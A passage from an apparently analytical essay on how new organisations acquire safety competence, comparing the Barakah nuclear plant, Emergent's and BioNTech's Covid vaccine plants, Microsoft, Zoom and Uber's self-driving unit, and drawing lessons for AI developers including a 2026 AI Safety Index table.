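Wealth and a guaranteed customer allowed the Emirates to wait, but they don't explain why it had to. The government had already hired experienced people from several countries, and would presumably have spent more if that could have made a crew ready in 2018. Freedom from competition also isn't enough to make an operator careful. Most American electricity companies of the 1980s had regional monopolies too, and the newcomers among them still had more trouble in their first year than experienced operators did. The regulator's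 decision to withhold the licence was probably as important as the money.

A poorer newcomer would be a better test. Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 reached criticality in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News. If its operators do equally well with less money, the sceptic's explanation will look weaker.

### What another newcomer would need

Some of Barakah's arrangements would work in almost any field. A newcomer can test experienced recruits on its own system, give its supplier a share in the operating company, and invite outside practitioners to criticise its work before launch. A government can set up a regulator before the first large contract and let it hire foreigners. FANR keeps eight inspectors permanently at the plant (Rasheed, 2026, *UAE regulator intensifies oversight of Barakah Nuclear Power Plant operations and safety*). A regulator could likewise place inspectors inside an AI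 company.

A frontier AI developer would find the reference plant harder to reproduce. Nawah's trainees could watch a nearly identical reactor run before they operated their own, and their skills should stay useful because the plant's design will change little over its planned 60 years. An AI developer trains a new model that nobody has operated before and may replace it within months, so a three-year course on that model would be pointless. The developer could get closer to having a reference plant by starting from another company's released model, whose failures are already partly known, or by practising on its own previous model.

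A new AI developer would also need the freedom to delay. Nawah lost revenue during its two-year wait but no customers, whereas an AI developer that waited two years would find that its competitors had released better models. Even the Emirates' own AI labs, which have the same wealthy state behind them, face competition that Barakah never did. An AI developer is unlikely to wait until its staff are ready unless an authority with FANR's power makes both it and its rivals wait.

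## Covid-19 vaccine plants: Emergent hired staff, BioNTech bought a working factory

Nawah could leave a finished reactor idle for two years until its operators were ready. Companies making Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had much stronger reason to hurry, because people were dying while they prepared. Emergent BioSolutions, an American contract manufacturer, and BioNTech, a German company with no product on the market, each had to reach commercial production within months. Emergent rapidly hired people for its Bayview plant in Baltimore, while BioNTech bought a working factory in Marburg, along with its staff.

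Both plants had to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that regulators set for making medicines, which cover matters such as cleaning, protective clothing, staff training and written records. Workers must report unexpected events as "deviations", and a quality unit reviews these and decides whether a batch can leave the plant. BioNTech (2021) noted when it announced the start of production at Marburg that testing the finished product cannot eliminate every risk. For example, a sample could miss contamination elsewhere in the same tank, so regulators also want evidence that a factory makes every batch in the same controlled way.

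### Warnings before the first batch

Emergent was new to this scale of production, though not to vaccines. It started in 1998 with an anthrax vaccine plant and later added smallpox and typhoid vaccines, according to Emergent (2021). In 2012 the US government made Emergent's Bayview factory a reserve plant for pandemics and biological attacks. Emergent then used it for an experimental flu vaccine, Ebola and Zika projects, and products still in clinical trials. Bayview had equipment for very large batches but little experience of commercial production.

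The fullest account of what followed is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The House Democratic majority's staff wrote it, and they had a political interest in a damning result because the Trump administration had awarded the contract. But they quoted Emergent's own emails at length, and regulators in several countries also found serious faults at the plant.

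The government knew about some of these faults before it signed the contract. On 1 April 2020 BARDA, the federal agency that funds medicines for health emergencies, recorded "substantial evidence" that Bayview was breaking GMP rules. The same month, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that employees lacked training in their particular tasks and that the plant did not properly separate areas to prevent mix-ups. On 24 May the government still awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines.

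Both customers audited Bayview in June. AstraZeneca found poor contamination control, and Johnson & Johnson criticised the disinfection programme. Both accepted Emergent's plans to correct the problems. But the FDA told Emergent on 11 June that it did not consider the plant "ready to support commercial operations".

Sean Kirk, Emergent's head of manufacturing, agreed in private. He wrote to a colleague that saying the quality systems could be improved was "a huge understatement", and that senior executives had heard this warning "for a few years". In July he assured AstraZeneca that Emergent was confident in the plant's quality systems and workforce. That month Emergent finalised agreements worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca. It started making commercial batches for AstraZeneca in late July, two months after the government contract and before it had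 fixed all the known defects.

### Hired staff and borrowed experts

Emergent knew it was short of experienced people. In reports to the government in July and August 2020, it acknowledged that most of its temporary employees had "little or no pharmaceutical experience". SabreTech had also relied on temporary workers to maintain ValuJet's aircraft. In September an internal document at Bayview read "Our risk is high!" and described the plant as lacking "commercial GMP compliance maturity".

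In October and November Emergent lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbial contamination. It told AstraZeneca that its own team did not have the expertise to deal with the problem, so AstraZeneca sent teams to Baltimore. They concluded that poor cleaning was part of the cause. AstraZeneca's chief microbiologist saw one worker without a hair net and another sitting on the floor. An Emergent executive noted AstraZeneca's complaint that staff lacked basics such as correct gowning and clean-room behaviour.

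None of this required special knowledge of AstraZeneca's vaccine. Experienced workers from almost any sterile drug factory would have known not to sit on the floor, and Emergent could have taught a newcomer the rule in a minute. It is harder to get hundreds of new people to follow many such rules on every shift, especially when few of their colleagues already have the habit.

Emergent had plenty of advice. On 16 November an outside consultant told the company, "I am stating very loudly that this work is NON-CGMP compliant". CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice. The congressional investigators could not establish whether Emergent took any immediate action. Three days after the warning, Johnson & Johnson's senior executives approved production at Bayview, although their own compliance director had pointed out Emergent's limited experience and continuing problems with mould. In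 December, contamination and equipment failure led to the loss of about 30 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

Bayview's senior quality director changed twice between August 2020 and April 2021. A Johnson & Johnson representative said this made it difficult to establish a working relationship, and AstraZeneca's representatives said such turnover was uncommon at their other contractors. Even when a customer sends experts, the plant needs someone who will stay long enough to apply their advice.

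### The contaminated batch

In February 2021 Emergent turned down several requests from Johnson & Johnson's quality staff to visit before an FDA inspection. About an hour before the inspectors' tour, employees removed yellow tags marking a possible quality problem from two containers of vaccine. They put the tags back that evening. An Emergent consultant wrote that, as they understood it, the purpose was to avoid drawing the FDA's attention. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that several senior managers, including some responsible for quality, knew about the removal.

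On 5 March Johnson & Johnson got an abnormal test result from one batch, which turned out to contain virus from AstraZeneca's vaccine. In its first investigation, Emergent identified a batch of growth medium as the probable source but did not consider the movements of the operator who had weighed its ingredients. Badge records and security cameras showed that this operator had entered the production areas for both vaccines, according to the FDA observations that Emergent reproduced in its reply. FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2021) concluded that there was "no assurance" that other batches were free of cross-contamination. Emergent said that tests on all its other batches found none.

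Staff were still making basic mistakes in April, when everyone at Bayview already knew about the contamination. An observer from Johnson & Johnson saw employees improperly cross a marked line between the warehouse and a protected area, and saw someone do it again after the area had been cleaned.

The government ended production of AstraZeneca's vaccine at Bayview on 11 April and paused production of Johnson & Johnson's five days later. FDA inspectors then listed nine faults, including unsanitary conditions, inadequate written procedures and poor training, according to PharmTech's *Emergent BioSolutions Hit with FDA Form 483*.

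The final checks stopped the contaminated batch, and Emergent says it never sent the batch on for further processing. Bayview's problems therefore led mainly to lost vaccine, and the congressional report contains no evidence that contaminated doses reached patients. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, told the investigators "Shame on us" and blamed the agency for assuming that Emergent's past manufacturing experience would be enough.

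### After the pause

Emergent used the pause to bring in more help. Mary Oates, formerly head of global quality operations at Pfizer, had already joined in November 2020 as senior vice-president for quality, reporting directly to the chief executive. In March and April 2021 Bayview also hired quality managers who had worked at Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine subsidiary Janssen and the contract manufacturer Catalent. Johnson & Johnson would monitor all production areas around the clock, and outside specialists would certify every new batch. Emergent told the FDA that its plan fully addressed the inspectors' observations.

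FDA inspectors disagreed in June, when they recorded ten concerns, including incomplete training records and staff who did not follow procedures for moving waste. They listed five concerns after another visit in July, but the agency did not object to a restart. Between August 2021 and February 2022, Emergent made 15 batches for Johnson & Johnson, and six failed.

Before the pause, about a third of AstraZeneca's commercial batches had failed. There is no sign that the pause, the new managers and the extra supervision made the plant much better. But the two vaccines are different and 15 batches is a small sample, so we can't conclude that the plant got worse.

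Foreign regulators found the same problems. European inspectors concluded in early 2022 that contamination was still "not under control", and Canada and South Africa rated the plant non-compliant, according to an August 2022 press release from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. By May 2022 the committees had counted about 390 million wasted doses, and in August they raised the total to 525 million.

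| Doses made at Bayview | Millions |
|---|---|
| Before the pause, lost to quality failures | 240 |
| Before the pause, expired in quarantine | 60 |
| After the restart, six failed batches | 90 |
| After the restart, the other nine batches | 135 |
| Total lost | 525 |
| Released by the FDA | 180 |

By these figures, only about a quarter of Bayview's output was usable, but not all the unusable doses were faulty. Sixty million expired, and the last 135 million became unusable after one of those nine batches failed inspection.

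Emergent BioSolutions' *Emergent Response to New Congressional Report* disputes the count published in May, arguing that it is very difficult to estimate how many doses an unfinished batch would have produced. That is a reasonable objection to the totals, but it does not affect the finding that six of 15 batches failed. Emergent also denies knowingly misleading the FDA and says that it often hosted its customers on site daily. It acknowledges that it had trouble converting a clinical-trial plant to commercial production and hiring enough staff, and says it was trying to do years of work in a few months. The company and its critics therefore largely agree about what it lacked, though they disagree about its honesty.

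Johnson & Johnson ended its agreement with Emergent in 2022. One of its senior representatives said that the evidence about the tags "signaled a shift from capability to misconduct". The lack of capability and the misconduct may be connected, because a quality unit that can't fix a problem in time for an inspection has more reason to hide it.

### A factory with its staff

BioNTech also had some experience before the pandemic. It held manufacturing licences and GMP certificates for making clinical-trial material, according to BioNTech's documents for a European vaccine tender. Like Bayview, it had never produced a vaccine commercially.

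On 17 September 2020, BioNTech announced that it would buy Novartis's GMP-certified plant in Marburg and take on all of its roughly 300 employees. BioNTech (2020) cited the team's experience as one reason it expected to convert the plant quickly. The site had made vaccines since 1904, but Novartis sold its vaccine division in 2015 and refitted Marburg to make antibodies, which went into commercial production in 2018. Williams (2021) describes the staff as skilled in making complex biological medicines, though none of those medicines was an mRNA vaccine.

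BioNTech therefore had to teach an experienced workforce a new process. The Marburg employees trained for it with colleagues from BioNTech's headquarters in Mainz, according to Healthcare Mittelhessen, a regional industry network. The software supplier Siemens reports that the conversion took five months instead of the usual period of about a year, and that the new process needed cleaner rooms than the old one. BioNTech was also in a hurry, so haste alone cannot explain what happened at Bayview.

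The certificate helped BioNTech less than the announcement might suggest, because Novartis's 2019 licence covered only active substances for biotechnological products, according to copies released with Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Antrag auf Auskunft nach dem Hessischen Datenschutz- und Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2021). BioNTech also planned to package the mRNA in tiny fat particles, a later stage of production, and it obtained a new licence for the altered plant. Buying the plant from Novartis gave BioNTech a team with established habits, but the company still had to satisfy regulators about its own product.

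In February 2021 the Marburg plant made its first mRNA. BioNTech then had to submit data from the first batches to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which would decide whether the plant could supply the public. Two laboratories would test the vaccine. BioNTech called them independent, although one was its own quality laboratory in another town. The other belonged to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's federal vaccine regulator.

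EMA approved the site in late March, six months after BioNTech announced the purchase. According to EMA's *Increase in vaccine manufacturing capacity and supply for COVID-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca* (2021), a new plant needs a national licence, GMP inspections and strong evidence that it can make vaccine consistently. BioNTech (2021) reported that by the time of the approval Marburg had 400 employees, half of them working in shifts around the clock. If all 300 original employees stayed, about 56 per cent of the possible pairs of employees could already have worked together under Novartis. The figure was 11 per cent in the example of a developer that triples its staff in a year.

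When a reporter from Time visited, the Marburg plant was producing eight million doses every three to seven days. Many technicians were still wearing their Novartis lab coats because there hadn't been time to order new ones. EMA approved another production line there in August 2021 (EMA, *Increase in vaccine manufacturing capacity for COVID-19 vaccines from BioNTech/Pfizer and Moderna*, 2021).

### What inspectors found at Marburg

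The evidence about the two plants is very unequal. Congressional investigators obtained Emergent's private emails, while most of the published detail about Marburg comes from BioNTech and its suppliers. A similar investigation of Marburg might have found embarrassing emails too.

Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *IFG 17/23 über FragdenStaat #26838Z* (2023) lists 12 inspections of plants involved in making BioNTech's vaccine, all attended by the institute's experts. Authorities in Hesse, the state that includes Marburg, led six of them, two of which took place between January and early March 2021, just before EMA's decision. The list doesn't include the plants' names or the findings. EMA's approval is therefore the best independent evidence that Marburg met the standard, but it doesn't show how many batches failed along the way. The approval also came under pressure, since German authorities had fast-tracked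 the plant's launch, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

Inspectors find faults at experienced plants too, so a list of faults would not settle the matter either. In July 2021 the FDA inspected Pfizer's plant in Andover, Massachusetts, which was already making the same vaccine under emergency authorisation, and issued formal observations, according to FDA's *Original Biologics License Application (BLA) STN 125742/0 Review Memorandum* (2021). The first, which Pfizer (2021) reproduces in its response, was that the plant had insufficient data to support the quality of one batch before release. Bayview stands out because its faults persisted through repeated inspections and so many of its batches failed.

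### How fair the comparison is

Emergent had a harder job than BioNTech. Its two vaccines consisted of modified viruses grown in living cells, a kind of production that Pisano found was difficult to learn in the laboratory. BioNTech's vaccine used mRNA, which enzymes make without living cells. Emergent also had to learn two customers' processes at once, while BioNTech was teaching its own. Making both vaccines at Bayview also allowed one to contaminate the other.

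This explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. Piles of rubbish and missing hair nets have little to do with the choice of vaccine. Emergent had only one vaccine to make after April 2021, and six of its next 15 batches still failed. A Johnson & Johnson representative said Bayview's rejection rate was typically higher than the company normally saw. Other plants could also make AstraZeneca's vaccine. On the day EMA approved Marburg, it approved a fourth plant to produce that vaccine's active substance.

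BioNTech would also have had more reason than Emergent to prevent failures, even if both plants had been equally skilled. AstraZeneca reported paying Emergent more than $21 million for 18 batches that failed, whereas BioNTech was making its own product and stood to lose the sales from any batch it threw away.

Going ahead at Bayview may even have been a sensible gamble in a pandemic, because each batch had to pass tests before reaching the public. The FDA eventually released 180 million doses. The federal government paid Emergent $330 million in total, or less than $2 per released dose, not counting what the customers paid. But the gamble depended on those tests, and employees who hid warning tags from inspectors were undermining inspections, another safeguard.

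The difference between the two workforces is the most convincing part of the comparison. Marburg's employees had to learn a new process, but they had already made medicines together under GMP. At Bayview, many workers were learning the process and basic GMP discipline at the same time, under quality managers who kept leaving. Oates had been replaced by October 2021, less than a year after arriving. An AI developer that buys an intact team could similarly expect it to bring habits such as recording anomalies. However, two plants cannot establish a general rule, and BioNTech could buy an experienced workforce only because Novartis had a suitable factory to sell.

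The evidence about the quality unit's power to stop production comes almost entirely from Bayview. Quality staff there could tag a suspect container, and Emergent rejected many batches. But the quality staff did not keep the production line closed until the plant was clean, and some of them knew that colleagues had removed the tags. Marburg had to pass EMA's review before its vaccine could reach the public, but this does not show whether its quality staff could have overruled a manager in a hurry.

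Emergent's use of advice is better documented. Britain's nuclear regulator worries about companies that cannot judge the expertise they buy, but Kirk and both customers understood the plant's weaknesses before the first commercial batch. By November 2020, government inspectors, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Emergent's own consultant had all found serious faults at Bayview, but production did not stop until the government intervened the following April.

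## Software companies that added safety after growing: Microsoft, Zoom and Uber's self-driving unit

Unlike Emergent, which kept its vaccine plant running through months of warnings, Microsoft paused work on new Windows features in early 2002 so that its programmers could look for security flaws. Zoom, the video-calling company, stopped adding features for a similar reason in 2020. Uber's self-driving unit stopped testing on public roads in 2018, but only after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

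All three companies had strong engineers and grew quickly before they took safety seriously. For Microsoft and Zoom, safety mostly meant security against attackers and eavesdroppers.

### Microsoft's security push

A major vulnerability in Windows XP came to light in 2001, only a few months after the product went on sale, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014). In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, emailed all employees that when new features conflicted with security, "we need to choose security".

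In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), Lipner and Howard, who both worked on Microsoft's security, describe what followed. Product groups trained all their developers, testers, managers and documentation writers, then held a "security push", a concentrated period of reviewing code and attacking their own software. This disrupted schedules so much that it would have been far harder without active support from top executives.

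Microsoft already had some of this expertise, because it had set up a central security team, the Secure Windows Initiative, well before 2002. The email and the push led product developers to take that team's advice much more seriously.

The push became the model for the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which spreads the same work over the whole life of a product:

- When a team starts planning, the central security team assigns it an adviser, who stays until release.
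- During design, the team works out what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and how to prevent that. This is called threat modelling. The team also switches off features that most users do not need.
- While programmers write the code, they use tools that scan it for common mistakes and "fuzzing" tools that feed it malformed input. They also review code by hand.
- Once the product is complete enough for outside users to try, the team holds another security push, which includes old code carried over from earlier versions.
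- Two to six months before the software is finished, the central team carries out a Final Security Review.
- After release, Microsoft investigates reported flaws and changes its tools or training to prevent similar ones.

Lipner and Howard warn against relying on the last check before release. If testers who attack the finished product find many flaws, the earlier steps have failed, and the team should revisit those steps as well as fix the flaws. An AI developer that hires outside testers shortly before a launch should respond to a long list of findings the same way. Lipner and Howard also prefer an in-house security team to contractors, because product teams need frequent access to it and must trust it with sensitive information.

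It took Microsoft almost four years to make all this routine. Final reviews began in late 2002 and early 2003. Lipner says in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior leaders authorised the SDL in about 2004. In March 2005 Howard told eWEEK that it was mandatory for about 90 per cent of products. The first products to go through the whole process, from inception to release, came out only that November, according to Microsoft (2005). Microsoft had plenty of money, an existing security team and a clear order from its chairman, so a newcomer without these should not expect to be faster.

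Code written before the reforms was a particular problem. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing* calls the age of code the best single indicator of how many vulnerabilities it may contain, and advises programmers to review all old code by hand. A company that postpones security while it grows therefore has more old code to review and fix later.

### Counting vulnerabilities before and after

The simplest evidence that the reforms worked is the number of security bulletins, the notices Microsoft published when it fixed flaws. Lipner and Howard report only one bulletin in two years for IIS 6, the web server in Windows Server 2003, and it concerned a component that was off by default. The Code Red worm had spread across the internet in 2001 through a flaw in an earlier version of the server.

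They also compared the first year of Windows Server 2003 with the first year of Windows 2000. For two other products, the database SQL Server and the email server Exchange, they compared equal periods before and after an update that followed a security push. These periods were 24 months for SQL Server and 18 months for Exchange. Bulletins fell in each comparison, but the counts have several flaws:

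- A bulletin can cover more than one vulnerability.
- Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it graded those bulletins itself afterwards.
- The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons follow the same product as it ages. Outsiders may have found the easy flaws first, in which case the numbers would have fallen anyway.
- The count depends on how hard people look. If researchers find 20 of the 100 flaws in an old product and 20 of the 50 in its replacement, the counts are equal although the new product has half as many flaws.

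Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* likewise questioned Microsoft's use of publicly discovered vulnerabilities as its measure of success. Vulnerability counts can also miss some of the SDL's benefit. Lipner argued in Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010) that the SDL had made the code more secure and the remaining flaws harder to exploit.

In 2005, Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions. Several products improved at once and attackers had no obvious reason to lose interest in Microsoft, so the improvement was probably real, but its size is much less certain.

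### What Microsoft had lost by 2023

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

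The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems use such keys to check that login tokens are genuine, so anyone who has a key can forge tokens that the systems accept. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw it also worked for business and government accounts.

Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It used to replace these keys by hand, but stopped that year after a large cloud outage. By 2023 it had neither finished a system to replace them automatically nor set up an alert for old keys. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service.

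The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It quoted Gates's 2002 email and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It also suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until it had made substantial security improvements, much as it had 22 years earlier.

Microsoft had a safe practice of replacing its keys and abandoned it, which is a clear case of what Dierickx and Cool call asset erosion. Other weaknesses look more like competence that Microsoft never built, despite its decades of experience in another kind of security. The SDL was mainly a method for writing software, but a company that runs an online service must also guard its keys and watch for intruders every day. Google had redesigned its identity system after attacks in 2009, and other large cloud companies also had protections that Microsoft lacked.

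Microsoft had also allowed a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company to connect to its network in 2021. A buyer that takes over an intact team gets its weaknesses along with its skills, and has to check for those weaknesses before connecting the two organisations.

### Zoom's 90 days

Zoom had much less time than Microsoft. Its user base grew from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Strangers were breaking into meetings, and security researchers kept finding new problems.

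On 1 April 2020 Zoom's founder, Eric Yuan, announced a 90-day freeze on all features unrelated to privacy, safety or security. Zoom had already made fixes that included removing Facebook's software from its iPhone app and dropping a tool that tracked whether participants were paying attention (Arizona State University, *April 1, 2020*, 2020). On 8 April it announced that it had created a council of security chiefs and hired Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, as an outside adviser (Zoom, 2020).

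Zoom made some repairs very quickly. Three weeks into the freeze, it announced version 5.0, with a stronger encryption standard. By July it had released more than 100 features under the plan, and meetings had passwords and waiting rooms by default, according to CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards*.

End-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants in a call decode it, took longer. Zoom's own servers held the keys to its meetings, and version 5.0 strengthened the encryption without changing that. Moving the keys to participants' devices required a new design, and any feature that depended on Zoom's servers decoding the call could no longer work in the same way.

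Zoom bought Keybase, a small encryption company, in May 2020 to get the necessary skills, and Keybase co-founder Max Krohn led the work. UC Today's *Zoom’s Halfway to Realizing 90-Day Security Plan* (2020) reported that Zoom was already collecting outside comments on a design about 50 days into its 90-day security plan. The feature reached users in late October, after Zoom dropped a plan to exclude users with free accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Zoom Strikes FTC Settlement Over Deceptive Privacy Practices*.

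Zoom released the product less than six months after buying Keybase's intact team. Nobody can say how long Zoom's existing engineers would have needed, but the purchase at least did not slow the work much. The task also suited a purchased team unusually well because it was well-defined engineering that the team already understood, whereas getting a whole company to check its own work is a broader task.

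### What the regulator still required

In November 2020 Zoom agreed to a proposed settlement with the FTC, set out in the agency's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020). The FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption since at least 2016 without providing it for all meetings. According to JD Supra's *FTC Announces Settlement with Zoom*, the false claims continued until April 2020, when Zoom's chief product officer acknowledged that the feature was generally unavailable. Zoom had also promised 256-bit encryption but used 128-bit keys.

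Another allegation concerned ZoomOpener, a web server that Zoom had secretly installed on Mac computers. It could reinstall the Zoom app without the user's permission. Apple removed the server from users' machines in 2019, so Zoom had a public warning about its practices well before the pandemic.

Not all of these failures came from a lack of skill. Zoom could have stopped making its false claim without the help of an encryption expert, and its quick upgrade in April suggests it could have offered stronger encryption earlier if it had wanted to.

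The settlement required Zoom to run a comprehensive security programme, including a security review of all new software, and prohibited it from making misleading statements about security (FTC). Zoom had already fixed most of the known faults. The programme was meant to help it find new ones, since fixing known faults does not prove that a company can do so. ITPro's *FTC finalizes settlement with Zoom* reported that the FTC made the order final in 2021 and that Zoom faced penalties if it did not comply.

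Two commissioners dissented from the FTC's settlement with Zoom. IAPP's *FTC Zoom agreement highlights security* points out that the settlement required no privacy programme and gave users no remedy. Zoom's recovery also provides little evidence of how well its new reviews worked over the following years.

### What Uber's unit lacked

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. By March 2018 the unit had more than 1,000 staff. On the evening of 18 March one of its test cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

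The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the inattention of the car's operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the collision. But the NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed.

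Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled the safety manager's duties, but had no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Because supervisors usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, the true number was probably higher.

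About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator per car let the company put more test cars on the road. It also meant there was no second operator who might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian.

Uber's software was not ready to compensate for an inattentive operator. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

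The software recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. If the strongest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, its system prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

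Uber had an understandable reason for each of these decisions, but the NTSB criticized the company for not managing their combined effect. Uber had removed one layer of protection after another until it was relying on a single person to stay alert while a machine did nearly all the driving, a task that people are known to do badly.

Arizona's committee for overseeing self-driving cars met only twice, and neither it nor two state agencies had collected safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

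### Whether hired experts changed Uber

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later, after internal and outside reviews. The table shows the main changes.

| Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|
| One operator in each car | Two operators |
| Supervisors rarely watched recordings | Cameras detect when the driver looks away, sound a chime and alert a supervisor |
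| Volvo's emergency braking off | Volvo's emergency braking on |
| No hard braking just to soften a crash | Hard braking even when a crash is unavoidable |
| Head of operations also responsible for safety | Separate safety department under an experienced safety manager |
| Speeds of up to 45 miles an hour | A one-mile loop at up to 25 miles an hour |

The new experts changed Uber's structure and at least some of its everyday practice. Uber moved operator training and operational safety into their department, which was independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. Any employee could also ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. Before the crash Uber had often ignored its own drug-testing policy, but it could now show the NTSB records of regular tests.

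Changing all of it would have taken much longer. Uber hired a manager with aviation experience to introduce a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding risks and checking that the controls work. Although the manager had introduced one for a previous employer, Uber expected full implementation to take four to five years, until about 2024. Microsoft needed about as long for the SDL. The NTSB concluded in November 2019 that the changes had only begun to address the unit's deficiencies.

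Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020, long before the system was due to be complete. The unit's record after the crash was also a weak test of the reforms, because it had restarted at low speeds on a short route. The safer rules were in place, but there is no way to know whether the unit would have kept them if it had started growing rapidly again.

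### Cheap faults and fatal ones

Uber's engineers took six months to fix the software fault that killed a pedestrian, and Zoom's engineers made their repairs only slightly faster. In a simulation by Uber, the September 2018 version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Repair speed was therefore not the main difference between the two companies.

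Outside researchers found many of the flaws in Zoom's and Microsoft's software and reported them, often before anyone had suffered serious harm, and the companies could send a repair to millions of users. Under these conditions, a capable software company can sometimes add safety late without serious consequences for itself, though its users suffer some harm. Uber could send out repairs too, but it learned how serious its fault was only when someone died.

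Uber would not have discovered the danger in time by building up a longer record of safe driving. Its cars had completed the 11-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, roughly 560,000 miles in total. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. Even a car ten times as dangerous as average would have had a better than 90 per cent chance of covering the same distance without a death.

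Some of the harm from software faults also cannot be undone. Microsoft could replace its stolen key but could not make the emails that the hackers had read private again. It investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft but still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, so it could not be sure that it had blocked the method they had used.

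AI developers face both kinds of fault. If a chatbot gives offensive answers, users will complain and the company may be able to correct it within days. But a developer may learn that its model helped someone build a weapon only after people have died. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, it also cannot recall the copies. Correcting offensive answers quickly is therefore weak evidence that a developer can prevent its models from helping people build weapons.

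Uber had warnings it could have used without waiting for a crash. Its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its trainers prepared them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. The trainers knew about a hazard the software did not account for, but Uber had no safety department to connect their knowledge with the software's design.

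## AI developers built from experienced people: Anthropic, Meta and recent start-ups

A young AI developer can earn better marks for safety than much older ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest comparison available, graded nine companies in July 2026 and gave the highest score to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

### How nine developers scored

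The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies against fixed standards. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The grades convert to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and a company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

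For Google DeepMind and Meta, the founding years below are those of DeepMind and of Meta's first AI laboratory.

| Company | Founded | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
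| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 2013 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Age alone does not explain this order. Alibaba Cloud, the oldest company in the table, scored a third as much as Anthropic, and among the six companies founded before 2023, the younger ones tended to score higher. But the three founded in 2023 took the bottom three places, which would have a 1 in 84 chance of happening if age made no difference. Perhaps a company needs a few years to build the basics, after which its choices matter more than its age.

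The youngest companies may also have cared less about safety. The index describes Mistral's leaders as the most dismissive of frontier AI risk, and xAI did worse in the latest edition than in the previous one, even though its added experience should have helped. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of age, money and motive.

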